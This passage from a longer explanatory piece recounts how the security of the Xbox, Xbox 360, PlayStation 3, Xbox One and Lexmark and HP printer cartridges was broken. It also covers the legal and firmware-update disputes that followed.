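*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) describes the startup sequence. Michael Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, which wanted to run Linux on the console. When the owner turned on an Xbox, the processor ran 512 bytes of startup code that decrypted and checked a small loader. The loader checked the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checked the digital signature on each game. The startup code was the root of trust, the component that must work correctly for every later check to be reliable.

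An owner could replace the flash memory chip that held the loader and kernel, so the startup code had to be somewhere harder to reach. The processor would have been ideal, but a custom one would have cost Microsoft far more than Intel's standard one. Microsoft instead put the code and its 128-bit decryption key in a support chip that was already custom-made.

The processor had to fetch the code from the support chip at every start, and the key crossed the circuit board unencrypted. The connection was a HyperTransport bus, a set of wires that carried 400 million bits a second on each data line. A former Microsoft employee confirmed to the hackers that the developers thought nobody could tap the bus. They had some reason to think so, since commercial analyzers for it cost upward of $25,000 and also needed an expensive logic analyzer to drive them (Huang, 2002, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*).

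Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found what looked like startup code in the Xbox's flash chip. The Xbox still started after he overwrote this code, so the real startup code had to be somewhere else. Huang thought the code he had overwritten was a deliberate decoy, but Steil says it was an old version that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident.

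Huang considered several ways to reach the real code. Opening the support chip would have required an electron microscope. The main memory had 128 data wires to tap, and the processor's own bus had at least 64. The HyperTransport bus was fast, but it had only ten signals to tap, and they ran in straight lines across the board with labels printed beside the clock wires.

Huang made a small circuit board whose edge matched the spacing of the wires and soldered it to them under a microscope. An FPGA left over from his thesis work collected the data four bytes at a time, which reduced the rate to a manageable 100 million groups a second. The recording didn't show where in the startup code each piece belonged, but a 512-byte block contains only 497 runs of 16 consecutive bytes, so Huang tried each run in turn as the key until one produced sensible output.

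The work took Huang three weeks of spare time and about $50 per board, not counting the MIT laboratory and the training, which Steil considers essential to Huang's success. Every Xbox then on sale contained the same key, so Huang had found a class break, which others could use without his laboratory or training.

Huang recommended that the startup code check a digital signature instead. The maker would create the signature with a private key that it never ships, and the console would check it with a public key. An owner who read the public key off the bus could not use it to forge a signature. However, the code for this check would probably not have fit in 512 bytes.

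### The other Xbox mistakes

The check on the loader was almost useless. The startup code decrypted the loader with a cipher called RC4 and then checked only the last four bytes. The designers expected any tampering to garble everything after it, but RC4 decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker with the key could rewrite the loader freely as long as the last four bytes came out right. Steil found that an older version of the code had used RC5, which would have spread the damage, and he suspects that the engineers replaced it with RC4 without understanding the difference.

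Another mistake came from a late change from AMD to Intel processors. If the check failed, the startup code switched itself off with its last instruction, at the top of the processor's address range. The designers expected the processor to halt when it ran past the end, as processors from AMD, which Microsoft had used in early development systems, do. Intel processors instead continue from address zero, where a hacker called visor placed an instruction that jumped to his own code.

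The startup code was also meant to stop untrusted commands from switching it off early. It blocked only one address for the switch, but the hardware ignored seven bits of the address, so 127 others also worked.

Modchips soon followed. The first needed 31 wires, but later ones needed nine because the Xbox would start from an external memory chip if its own seemed empty. The factory used this feature to load the software. Some of these modchips pressed against the board with spring-loaded pins and required no soldering.

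Microsoft responded by scrapping thousands of support chips and making new ones with a different key and an added check. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new secret within two weeks of the new consoles appearing. Its members connected one processor pin to ground. This turned on a compatibility feature from 1980s PCs, which made the processor start at an address one megabyte lower, in ordinary flash memory. The added check was faulty, because flipping two particular bits of a 32-bit word left its result unchanged. Visor's method also still worked. Microsoft did not replace the chip a second time, which Steil attributes to the cost.

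Other attacks worked without opening the console. Many games mishandled saved-game files, so a doctored file on a USB stick could take control when the player loaded it. Because Xbox games ran with full privileges, a flaw in any of them exposed the whole machine. The Linux project then found that the console's menu program checked every file it loaded except two fonts, and used a faulty font to start Linux each time the console was turned on.

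Microsoft fixed the flaw in the menu program, so owners reinstalled the old version. When Microsoft made new consoles reject that version, the hackers renamed another Microsoft program that had the same flaw. Microsoft blocked that program too, and the hackers used a third, which Microsoft could not block because its online games ran it at every start.

### The Xbox 360's processor

For the Xbox 360, released in 2005, Microsoft commissioned a custom processor from IBM and put the root of trust inside it. According to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, the startup code and encryption circuits were on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so no key had to cross the circuit board.

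The chip also had 768 fuses, tiny links that the console could permanently burn. Some held a key unique to that console, so reading the key from one Xbox 360 didn't help anyone find the key of another. Others recorded which software was out of date. Once an update burned one of these fuses, older software would no longer start. This was meant to stop owners from going back to a version with a known flaw.

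The processor encrypted programs before storing them in main memory, with a new random key at every start. For the most sensitive four megabytes, it also kept checksums on the chip and stopped if the data in memory no longer matched them. A tap like Huang's on the memory wires would have recorded only encrypted data.

A 256-kilobyte supervising program, the hypervisor, controlled everything else on the Xbox 360. Only the hypervisor could load a new program, and it accepted only programs signed by Microsoft. An attacker could no longer take over the console by crashing a game with a doctored saved-game file, because the game could not run its own data as a program.

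Two versions of the Xbox 360's hypervisor from about October 2006 contained a serious bug. Games requested services from the hypervisor using one of 97 valid numbers. It checked only the lower 32 bits of the number but used all 64 to look up the service. An attacker could put a valid number in the lower half and use the upper half to redirect the lookup to memory that the processor did not protect. The hackers called this the King Kong exploit, after the game they used to reach the bug. icode4.coffee suggests that the compiler introduced the bug while optimizing the code.

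Microsoft soon corrected the mistake, and attackers then tried to return consoles to the flawed versions. This required passing a check on a 16-byte value that they could not calculate without the console's own key. But the check stopped at the first wrong byte, and according to slides from the University of Arizona, its timing differed by 2,200 microseconds between right and wrong guesses. Attackers could therefore find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. They had to repeat the attack on each console because each had its own value. Microsoft eventually blocked this route too, and according to the slides, three years then passed without a major exploit.

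### The disc drive the console trusted

A copied game passed the signature check without any flaw in the processor, because it was still the program that Microsoft had signed. To reject the copy, the console also had to check whether the disc was an original, and only the disc drive could examine the disc.

The Xbox 360's hypervisor queried the drive about the disc and checked the responses. Attackers rewrote the drive's software so that it returned an original disc's responses when a copy was in the tray. This was the PlayStation modchip's method, now carried out by the drive itself. *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues of the group fail0verflow (2010), lists it as the first successful attack on the Xbox 360.

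Modified drive software let Xbox 360 owners play copied games but not run their own software, because the hypervisor still rejected any program without Microsoft's signature. Once somebody had written the modified software, others only had to copy it into each console's drive. The per-console keys and encrypted memory did not stop owners from playing copied games.

### A comparison that succeeded wrongly

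An attack in 2011 finally let owners run any program on then-current Xbox 360 consoles. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* gives the account of the attack's main author, a hacker known as GliGli. He found that a very short pulse on the processor's reset pin made the processor carry out some instructions wrongly instead of restarting. The pulse was especially effective at making a comparison return "no differences".

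Early in startup, a loader hashed the next loader and compared the result with a stored hash. GliGli put his own loader in flash memory. Its hash did not match the stored one, so the console should have rejected it. On the first models, the attack then went as follows.

1. A small added chip watched a diagnostic signal that the console gave out as it passed each stage of startup.
2. Shortly before the comparison, the chip activated a pin that slowed the processor by a factor of 128.
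3. It waited until the comparison was about 62 percent complete and sent a reset pulse 100 nanoseconds long.
4. It let the processor return to normal speed. If the pulse had worked, the processor accepted the false loader and ran it.

Slowing the processor made the comparison last much longer, which made the timing manageable. The added chip timed the pulse with the console's 48-megahertz standby clock. On average, about 25 percent of tries succeeded, and the first models usually started within 30 seconds.

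An unmodified console stopped trying to start after five failed attempts. A support chip controlled those restarts, and GliGli changed the chip's software so that the console would keep trying until the glitch worked. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* confirms that Microsoft had not protected this software with a signature. The processor's exposed reset pin, the pin that controlled its speed and the diagnostic signal were enough for the attack, so the attacker did not need to read any secret from the processor.

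On later, slimmer models, GliGli could not find the speed pin, so he slowed the clock through another chip, which was less effective. He also had to alter an encrypted loader without knowing the console's key. The loader was again encrypted with RC4, which combines each byte of the program with one byte of a key-dependent stream. Anyone who knows the original program can therefore work out the stream and use it to encrypt a replacement. GliGli correctly guessed that the first few bytes matched a loader he already had from an older console, which let him insert a small program that read out the key.

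Microsoft could not remove the flaw from slim consoles it had already sold. The first loader did not check the fuses that marked old software, so an owner could always start with a vulnerable copy. *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015) also describes the attack as generally impossible to patch. According to Positive Labs, an update forced owners of older models onto the less reliable method, which could take minutes to start a console and remained the only option for almost six years. Researchers later restored the faster slowdown method, then programmed the console's support chip to send the pulse, so owners no longer needed an added chip. Reset glitching did not work on the next console, the Xbox One, according to *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* on Schneier on Security.

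The hypervisor's software resisted attack much better. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes a second way to defeat it, which the author found nearly 20 years after the console's launch and after seven years of professional security work. By then, the reset glitch had long made such an attack unnecessary for most owners.

### How Sony's repeated number revealed its key

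Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3), released in 2006, also had a hypervisor, and the console decrypted its system software in an isolated part of the processor. Until 2010, Sony let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. The hypervisor blocked Linux from accessing games and most of the graphics hardware.

George Hotz, known as Geohot, attacked the PlayStation 3's hypervisor from Linux in early 2010. He glitched the memory wires as the hypervisor was taking back a piece of memory, so Linux kept access to it. The hypervisor later stored its own tables there, and Hotz could rewrite them. The Xbox 360's memory checksums would have made this much harder.

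A commercial device called PSJailbreak appeared the same year. It plugged into a USB port and imitated several USB devices in a sequence that corrupted the memory of the PS3's operating system. The device did not defeat the hypervisor, but Sony's hypervisor, unlike Microsoft's, did not block unsigned programs, so control of the operating system was enough to play copied games. Sony fixed the flaw, but attackers used a leaked Sony repair program to reinstall the old software.

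fail0verflow then attacked the isolated part of the processor. Its software copied in a list of programs that Sony had banned, but it accepted whatever length the list claimed to have. An oversized list overwrote the code that was reading it, which let the group extract the decryption keys. With these they could read the signatures on Sony's own programs.

Sony signed programs with a standard method called ECDSA. For each signature, the signer takes a hash of the program, e, the private key, k, and a number, m, that must be random, secret and different every time. The signer calculates R from m alone and then calculates S. R and S together form the signature. Sony used the same m repeatedly, so two signatures had the same R:

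S<sub>1</sub> = (e<sub>1</sub> + kR) / m

S<sub>2</sub> = (e<sub>2</sub> + kR) / m

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key and leaves m as the only unknown:

m = (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>) / (S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>)

With m known, either signature yields the private key:

k = (mS<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>) / R

As an invented example with tiny numbers, suppose R = 3 and two programs with hashes of 4 and 9 have signatures S<sub>1</sub> = 5 and S<sub>2</sub> = 6. Then m = (4 − 9) / (5 − 6) = 5, and k = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a fixed number, but the algebra is the same. Anyone who sees the same R in two signatures can also tell that the signer has made this mistake.

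fail0verflow presented the result in Berlin on December 29, 2010. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) reported the same day that it could let hobbyists sign their own programs. In an online discussion that Grieu took part in, a contributor quoted the observation that each type of loader seemed to have its own signing key and its own fixed m. The mistake was therefore not a single slip with one file.

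In comments on *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (samzenpus, 2010), a post on the technology site Slashdot, fail0verflow member Marcan said that computing Sony's private key took milliseconds and that the consoles checked signatures correctly. The fault was in the program Sony used to create the signatures. Sony had kept the key out of the console, as Huang recommended in 2002, but attackers could compute it from the signatures.

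Sony could generate a new key and sign properly from then on. Marcan doubted that this would help much, because owners could return to older software and attackers could still decrypt whatever Sony released. In early January 2011 Hotz published a master key. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal explains that the key let outsiders write system software that a PS3 would accept as Sony's own, and that hackers quickly unpacked the updates Sony issued in response. Sony sued Hotz and others.

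### What each further console cost to unlock

All of these attacks took expert work to find, but they left different amounts of work for each console.

| Attack | What attackers found | Work on each further console |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox bus tap, 2002 | A key shared by every console of that version | Fit a modchip |
| Xbox 360 drive attack | Drive software that approves copies | Rewrite the drive's software |
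| Xbox 360 reset glitch, 2011 | The right moment for a pulse | Solder in a chip and rewrite flash memory |
| PS3 signing failure, 2010 | Sony's private keys | Install signed software |

The PS3 failure was the clearest class break. The attackers had the same secret key as the maker, so any console that still accepted that key would run their programs, and distributing those programs cost almost nothing. The exposure of the Xbox key was also a class break, though owners needed a modchip to use the key until saved-game attacks made the modchip unnecessary.

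The reset glitch is harder to classify. GliGli's discovery applied to every console of a given model, but somebody still had to open each one, solder wires to it and prepare a copy of its own flash memory. Per-console keys added to that work. In the cost test, they kept c from falling to almost zero but did not raise it enough to stop the trade. Manufacturers in China mass-produced the added chips, and installers needed practice rather than GliGli's knowledge.

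### Whether removing Linux drew the attackers

fail0verflow argued that the PS3 had lasted four years because skilled hackers had no reason to attack it. The group compared it with eleven other devices, including the iPhone, the original Xbox and a satellite receiver. None of them had lasted more than 12 months, and in almost every case the people who broke the lock had wanted to run Linux or their own programs. Piracy was usually a side effect of their work. On this view, Sony lost its protection when it released a slimmer PS3 without Linux in 2009 and removed the option from older consoles in April 2010.

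Before the PS3 existed, Steil had similarly argued that Microsoft gave Linux users, hobbyist programmers and pirates a reason to work together by using a single lock against all three. Sony supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil knew of no Linux hackers who attacked it. SiliconANGLE (January 2011) also concluded that Sony had brought the PS3 attack on itself.

The people making this claim were mostly the attackers, who had an interest in blaming Sony. One Slashdot reader replied that plenty of people had wanted to pirate PS3 games or use the graphics hardware from Linux all along, and credited the delay to Sony's good outer defenses. For example, the PS3 blocked the saved-game attacks that had opened other consoles, and its security did not depend on the disc drive being unmodified. Marcan had argued the opposite earlier in the discussion, writing that he had yet to meet anyone who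 was actively attacking the PS3 before the change and later achieved anything notable.

The dates fit fail0verflow's account only loosely. The group counted 12 months of real effort, but its talk came about 16 months after the slim console went on sale and nearly nine months after the April update. Hotz had announced his attack before that update, and the Linux option had let him run his own code next to the hypervisor. Restoring Linux does not explain the interest of PSJailbreak's makers, who sold a product that people used for piracy.

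The removal of Linux probably affected when hackers broke the PS3, since marcan and his colleagues did much of the decisive work and know their own motives first-hand. But the flaws already existed. Sony had been publishing signatures that reused the same number, and anyone who could decrypt two of them could have found the key. The Xbox 360 never offered Linux and attracted the same kind of hacker from the start, yet its hypervisor held up far better. The PS3's four years without a public break were therefore weak evidence of its strength.

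### Bans from the online network

Microsoft and Sony also ran a check on their own servers, where console owners could not patch it. They could block a modified console from their online services. Its owner could still play alone but lost access to online opponents and the maker's store.

Sony used the same dependence to remove Linux from the PlayStation 3. According to The Escapist's *Self-serving Small Print*, Sony gave owners a choice on April 1, 2010 between installing the update and losing OtherOS, or refusing it and losing the PlayStation Network, including online games and any credit left in their accounts.

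A ban lowers V, the value of an unlocked console in the cost test, by whatever the owner would have gained from the network. It doesn't make the console harder to unlock, so F and c stay the same. The loss may be most of the console's value for somebody who bought it to play against friends online, but it is very small for somebody who runs Linux on it or plays copied games alone.

A maker that bans consoles also has to identify the right ones. Techdirt's *Hackers Claim They Can Unban Banned PS3s While Banning Unmodded PS3s* (2011) reports that hackers said they could restore banned consoles and get innocent owners banned instead. If they were right, Sony's servers relied on an identity that a modified PS3 could change. A ban also gives the owner one less reason to accept the maker's updates, because the owner has already lost access to the network.

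## Printer cartridge chips and firmware updates, 2002 to 2026

Printer makers, like console makers, often sell the machine cheaply and earn their profit on what the customer buys for it later. Gelling describes a New Zealand company that paid $60 for an Epson printer and would have paid about $80 to replace the ink with Epson's own (*Why printer brands don’t want you to buy cheap ink*). A lock on the cartridge protects the profit on cartridges from cheaper rivals. *Copyright and DRM* traces cartridge chips to a 1996 Xerox printer.

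The attackers are independent companies that make or refill cartridges. They buy genuine chips, work out how the chips operate and manufacture replacements, so one success can supply chips for millions of cartridges. According to *Tamper Resistance*, both the printer makers and the independent cartridge makers were acting lawfully. The independents therefore didn't have to hide as pirates did, and could advertise, hire engineers and defend themselves in court.

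### How a printer checks a cartridge

*Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes the lock on some Lexmark laser printers. Lexmark sold certain toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them empty. A chip on each cartridge enforced the agreement.

The printer checked the cartridge's chip whenever someone turned the printer on or opened and shut its door. The printer and the chip each calculated a short code from data in the chip's memory, using a published method called SHA-1. If the two codes didn't match, the printer displayed an error message and did not print.

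Static Control Components, a North Carolina company, sold a chip called SMARTEK that passed this check. The company boasted in its advertising that the fastest computer available would need years to try every possible 8-byte combination, which is as many combinations as a KeeLoq car key has. Static Control had reverse engineered the lock instead of trying them all.

The printer also copied a tiny program from the chip to estimate how much toner was left. As a second check, it calculated a checksum from the program's bytes and stopped if the result differed from a value stored elsewhere on the chip. Static Control therefore put an exact copy of Lexmark's program on its own chip, and Lexmark sued.

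The printer's own software determines whether it will print, so an owner could in principle patch that software, as crackers patched programs that checked for a dongle. But a cartridge company needs a method that works for customers who would never modify a printer. With a clone chip, they only have to insert the cartridge.

Anderson reports that a printer may silently drop from 1,200 dots per inch to 300, rather than refuse to print, when it detects a rival's cartridge. Printer makers also used cartridge chips to impose expiry dates and limits on ink use in 2003, and later added region codes that stopped a recently bought British HP printer from using American cartridges.

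### The clone-chip industry

Chip makers publish little about how they copy a particular chip, but the general methods are well known. A laboratory strips the chip layer by layer, as Atari's engineers did, but software can now reconstruct the circuit from electron-microscope photographs. Laboratories can rent the equipment and buy the software, so Anderson considers skilled reverse engineers the scarce resource.

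In RTM World's *Chips and Firmware Updates and Lock Out Strategies*, Adrian Rees, Static Control's technical director, says the company was the first independent supplier to offer replacement chips, and that in 2004 it released a "universal" chip that worked in several models of cartridge. In 2011 it released a chip for Lexmark's T650 printer, whose original chip had many layers of security and took significant effort to copy. Rees has an interest in making his company sound capable, but Lexmark's lawsuits confirm that Static Control's chips worked.

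Static Control had about 1,000 employees in 2004, though the company also made other products. RTM World's *HP Continues its Cyber Scare Campaign over Chips* puts independent suppliers' share of the world market at 10 percent for color cartridges and up to 30 percent for black-and-white ones. RTM World serves those suppliers. Its figures include refilled cartridges as well as new copies, so they don't show how many clone chips the industry sells.

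Ninestar, a Chinese manufacturer of chips and cartridges formerly called Apex Technology, is probably the largest company in the business. It bought Static Control in 2015 and led the group of investors that bought Lexmark in 2016. For several years, it therefore had a stake in both a printer maker that locked its cartridges and a chip maker that defeated such locks.

### Lexmark v. Static Control

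Lexmark sued in December 2002, and in February 2003 a federal judge barred Static Control from selling its SMARTEK chip while the case continued. The ban kept the chip off the market for about 20 months, until the Sixth Circuit lifted it in October 2004. The Register's *Lexmark suffers second knock back in DMCA case* (2005) reports that the court then refused to reconsider.

Lexmark claimed, among other things, that Static Control had infringed the copyright in its toner program, which was 37 or 55 bytes long, depending on the printer. Changing any of those bytes would have made the checksum fail and stopped the printer. The Sixth Circuit held that the program was therefore acting as part of the lock, and that on the evidence so far copyright did not protect it. Lexmark had added its stock symbol, LXK, to the code, but the printer included those letters in the checksum too.

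Atari Games had lost a similar argument over Nintendo's lock chip in 1992. The Sixth Circuit distinguished the two cases because Nintendo's console checked only the signals a program produced, while Lexmark's printer checked the program itself, which gave Lexmark's rival a reason to copy every byte.

This part of the ruling depended on evidence that might have changed at trial. The lower court believed that Static Control could have written its own toner program and found a matching checksum value in at most 256 tries. An expert testified that this was "computationally impossible" without knowing more about how the check worked, and Lexmark did not dispute the testimony.

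Lexmark also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans the sale of devices that circumvent a lock on access to a copyrighted work. The lower court took "access" to mean "make use of", so a lock that stopped the printer from working counted as controlling access to the software inside (Stanford CIS, 2004). The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read that software from its memory. It compared the chip to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door had none. Courts had applied the law to PlayStation locks, but those controlled access to the games themselves.

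The ruling did not prevent Lexmark from building a stronger lock. A court could also rule differently if a maker encrypted its printer's software, because this ruling depended on buyers being able to read the software. Anderson concludes that, after this case and a similar one about garage-door openers, manufacturers and their competitors could hire the best cryptographers and codebreakers, respectively, that they could find.

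### Impression Products v. Lexmark

Lexmark had also patented parts of its cartridges, as Stanford Fair Use's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int’l, Inc* (2012) notes. It used patents against companies that refilled its discounted cartridges, including a small firm called Impression Products. These companies bought the empty cartridges, replaced the chips and resold the cartridges.

In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*. It held that a company's patent rights in a cartridge end when it sells the cartridge, whatever conditions it attaches and whether it sells in the United States or abroad. Lexmark might still enforce the single-use agreement as a contract with the customer who accepted it, but it could not use its patents to stop a refiller who later acquired the empty cartridge.

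The decision did not require Lexmark's printers to accept refilled cartridges, so a manufacturer that could no longer sue a refiller for patent infringement could still try to make the refilled cartridge fail. The two Lexmark cases therefore made the refill business legally safer for Lexmark's rivals and made the technical lock more important.

### Changing the check after sale

Lexmark's 2002 printers shipped with a fixed cartridge check, but a printer connected to the internet can receive a new check through a firmware update, which replaces the software inside the printer. In 2016, HP used such an update to make some of its office inkjet printers reject third-party cartridges with cloned chips, "even if they had previously functioned", according to HP's *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016). HP calls the feature Dynamic Security.

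Customers suddenly found that they could not print. Meyer (2016), in *HP Inc Backtracks On Its Controversial Printer Lockdown*, reports that 10,000 people signed an open letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asking HP to restore the printers and promise never again to limit its products in this way. HP apologized for poor communication and offered an optional update that removed the feature from the affected models, but said it would keep using methods that might block other companies' cartridges. HP now warns on its website that updates can block cartridges "that work today".

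A firmware update can change only the printer, which must still accept the millions of genuine cartridges already in homes and shops. Any new check must therefore look for something that genuine chips already do and clones do not. Such a check can catch clones that only replay recorded exchanges, but a clone that reproduces the whole original chip is much harder to detect.

Updates also change the result of the cost test, because each one can shorten the time a clone maker has to recover its investment. In an invented example, analyzing a chip costs $300,000, each clone costs $1 to make, and a working clone adds $20 to the value of a cartridge. Over a million cartridges, the analysis adds only 30 cents to each. If updates force the clone maker to repeat the analysis after every 50,000 cartridges, it adds $6 to each, bringing the total cost of a clone to $7. The business is still profitable,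 although the clone maker must also replace the cartridges that the updates disable.

Satellite broadcasters had used renewal in the same way against pirate smartcards in the 1990s. In Anderson's account, pirates were selling clones within months of each new card, but operators didn't want to replace cards more than once a year, because each cost several dollars and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. So operators bought pirate cards, looked for differences from genuine cards, and broadcast small programs that only genuine cards ran correctly. Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was still losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards in mid-1995. Later cards had secret encryption circuits in the processor, which only a handful of laboratories could copy. The industry hired many of those laboratories and had leading pirates jailed or sued out of business. HP was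 in a weaker position because it could not have its rivals jailed for making compatible chips, and its customers could print without receiving updates, whereas satellite viewers needed the broadcast signal to get a picture.

### From one update to the next

HP continued to release updates that affected rival cartridges. On January 24, 2025, it issued one for printers that used its 95X series, according to The Recycler's *IAICON issues firmware update alert* (2025). IAICON, a supplier of printer parts, warned that some of the printers might display "Non-HP Chip Detected" and stop working with its customers' cartridges.

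The next reported example came a year later. RTM World's *I-ITC Claims HP Firmware Update Disabled Select Cartridges* reports that HP released firmware 2602A/B on January 29, 2026. The International Imaging Technology Council (I-ITC) said the update affected 11 printer models and disabled certain remanufactured cartridges, which are used cartridges refilled and restored by another company. I-ITC represents companies that sell such cartridges, so it has an interest in blaming HP, but its claim is consistent with HP's own warning about what updates can do. The affected cartridges probably had replacement chips, because HP says its printers accept cartridges that keep their original chips.

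Clone makers have also learned to update their products. Rees says that Static Control quickly finds a solution after a firmware update and that its chips can be reprogrammed locally, which could keep a warehouse full of cartridges from becoming worthless. Jeff Cartridge, who sells ink online in New Zealand, told Gelling that he can usually solve the problem by sending the customer an updated cartridge. These are sellers' claims, but compatible cartridges are still on sale ten years after the first Dynamic Security dispute, which supports them.

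Cartridge says the updates still make compatible cartridges for HP printers far more expensive than those for other brands, and that he doesn't know when the next update will arrive or what it will do. Some of his customers find it cheaper to throw away an HP printer and buy another make than to pay for HP ink. An update can therefore protect HP's ink sales even if its chips can still be cloned, provided enough customers decide that cheap cartridges are too unreliable.

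### Reusing genuine chips

A company that refills an HP cartridge can leave the original chip in place. HP says Dynamic Security does not affect such cartridges. The refiller doesn't have to break any cryptography, because the chip is genuine and passes the printer's check. Adapters for imported Super Nintendo games similarly used the key chip in a licensed game.

HP would have difficulty ending the reuse of genuine chips with a general firmware update, because a check that rejected those chips could also reject cartridges its own customers had bought. But a refiller who relies on reuse is limited by the supply of used genuine cartridges or chips, while a factory can make as many clones as it can sell.

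HP printers also have a setting called Cartridge Protection, which permanently ties a cartridge to the first printer that uses it. RTM World says this reduces the supply of reusable chips. Owners can turn the setting off, but that may not help a refiller whose used cartridges come from printers where it was on. Another setting, Cartridge Policy, makes the printer accept only original HP cartridges until the owner disables the setting.

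### Refusing updates

A printer's owner can also keep the old cartridge check by refusing new firmware. Static Control tells customers not to update their printers, to keep a copy of firmware that works with their cartridges and to make sure the printer allows them to reinstall it. Attackers similarly reinstalled older, vulnerable software on Xbox 360 consoles, until Microsoft's fuses blocked those versions. Gelling describes a business whose Epson printer stopped recognizing its ink after an update and would not accept the earlier firmware. Epson said any effect on third-party ink was unintended.

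Manufacturers have several ways to make it harder for printer owners to refuse firmware that rejects cartridges. Rees describes "time-bomb" firmware, which the maker can install at the factory and which starts rejecting cartridges at a later date. He also says a new cartridge can carry an update on its chip and install it in the printer. Neither method requires the printer to be online when it starts rejecting cartridges.

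HP says that most of its printers let the owner choose between automatic updates and a notification with the option to decline. But it requires automatic updates for certain services, including Instant Ink. Cartridge told Gelling that owners of later HP printers could no longer turn updates off, and that some had agreed during setup to use only HP cartridges for the life of the printer. HP's statement covers only "most" printers, so it does not rule out such models.

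Refusing updates can also leave security flaws in place. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1996* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, describes a flaw that could stop certain HP OfficeJet Pro printers from accepting network connections. It affects firmware older than version 001.2602A. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1997* lists the same version as the fix for a second flaw, which could expose information from an OfficeJet Pro 8710. That version number matches the update I-ITC complained about. If it is the same release, some owners had to choose between fixing these flaws and keeping their cheaper cartridges. HP could have avoided this by releasing the security fixes separately from the cartridge check.

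### HP's security argument

HP says blocking other companies' chips also protects customers from hackers. HP's *Secure printer cartridges you can trust* states that its office cartridges introduced since 2015 use the kind of chip found in bank cards, and that nobody else can modify the chip's firmware after manufacture. Rival chips may use general-purpose processors whose firmware an attacker could replace.

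HP has some evidence that third-party cartridge chips can be a security risk. According to RTM World, HP paid researchers to look for flaws, and one of them broke into a printer through a third-party ink cartridge with a reprogrammable chip. The researchers failed to do the same with HP's chips. HP released firmware in September 2022 to fix the flaws they had found, but its staff said afterward that third-party chips "may still pose a risk".

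RTM World replies that clone chips are reprogrammable because HP keeps changing how its printers check cartridges, and that HP's printers are reprogrammable too. The first argument is the stronger one, because HP's updates give suppliers a reason to make chips that can be changed after sale, which is the feature HP considers dangerous. The comparison with printers is weak, since HP's office printers check new firmware for HP's digital signature, while the concern about some clone chips is that anyone can alter them.

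The researcher's attack also depended on a flaw in the printer. A printer has to receive data from a chip before it can accept or reject the chip, so it must handle malicious data safely even if it accepts only HP cartridges. Fixing the flaw protects customers whichever cartridge they use. Gelling reports that when HP's chief executive warned in 2024 that non-HP cartridges could infect a network with malware, security experts called the comments disingenuous.

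### Canon runs out of chips

In 2022, a global semiconductor shortage led Canon to ship some toner cartridges without chips. Some of its office printers then displayed warnings that the genuine Canon toner might be counterfeit. Canon's German branch told customers how to dismiss the warning and continue printing, but cautioned that the printer might not report the toner level correctly.

The shortage showed that these printers could print without the chip. Rees argues that it also undermined manufacturers' claims that firmware restrictions were necessary for security. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a hostile chip might send malicious data to the printer, which a cartridge with no chip can't do. The more practical problem for manufacturers was that a lock requiring a chip in every cartridge depends on an uninterrupted supply of chips. Canon could keep its customers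 printing only because these printers let users override the warning.

### Penalties and the EPEAT rule

HP has had to pay over some of its cartridge restrictions. Gelling lists a €10 million fine from the Italian regulator and a $1.5 million class-action settlement in California. After Australia's consumer regulator brought a case in 2018, buyers whom HP had not warned about the restriction received AU$50 each. None of these outcomes stopped HP from blocking cartridges elsewhere. A company can also reduce its risk of complaints about missing warnings by stating the restriction more clearly.

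EPEAT, a voluntary program that certifies electronics as environmentally responsible, launched version 2.0 in December 2025. TechSpot reports that the new version requires certified printers not to block remanufactured cartridges. HP released the disputed firmware the following month. According to I-ITC, HP had helped develop the new criteria since 2023 and had registered computers and monitors under them, but it had not registered any printers, which remained listed under the earlier standard.

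## The Xbox One from its 2013 launch to the 2026 break

The Xbox One, Microsoft's successor to the Xbox 360, went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly took control of its boot ROM until March 2026. Microsoft's Tony Chen had worked on preventing Xbox piracy since 2011, according to his staff profile (*Tony Chen*). In a security conference talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had opened every earlier console to piracy, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years. His claim is weaker for the PlayStation 4, because *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, The CyberSec Guru's blog account of the 2026 attack, lists it among the consoles that attackers did break.

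### The owner as the attacker

PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but on an Xbox the attacker may be the owner, hoping to cheat online or play games without paying. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of another talk by Chen from the firmware company 3mdeb, compares securing the console to building a shelter on hostile territory that is still easy to enter with the right key.

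Chen's team assumed that the owner could tap or drive every pin on every chip. The team distrusted all data from the flash memory, hard disk, disc drive and main memory, because an owner could replace any of these with a device that imitated it. It trusted only the main processor chip, whose features were about 28 nanometers across, too small for a pirate to alter at a reasonable price.

According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. In the cost test, this treats V, the value of an unlocked console, as roughly $600 and tries to keep F/N + c above it. Microsoft didn't try to stop attackers who could spend thousands of dollars on the equipment that chip makers use to inspect their own products.

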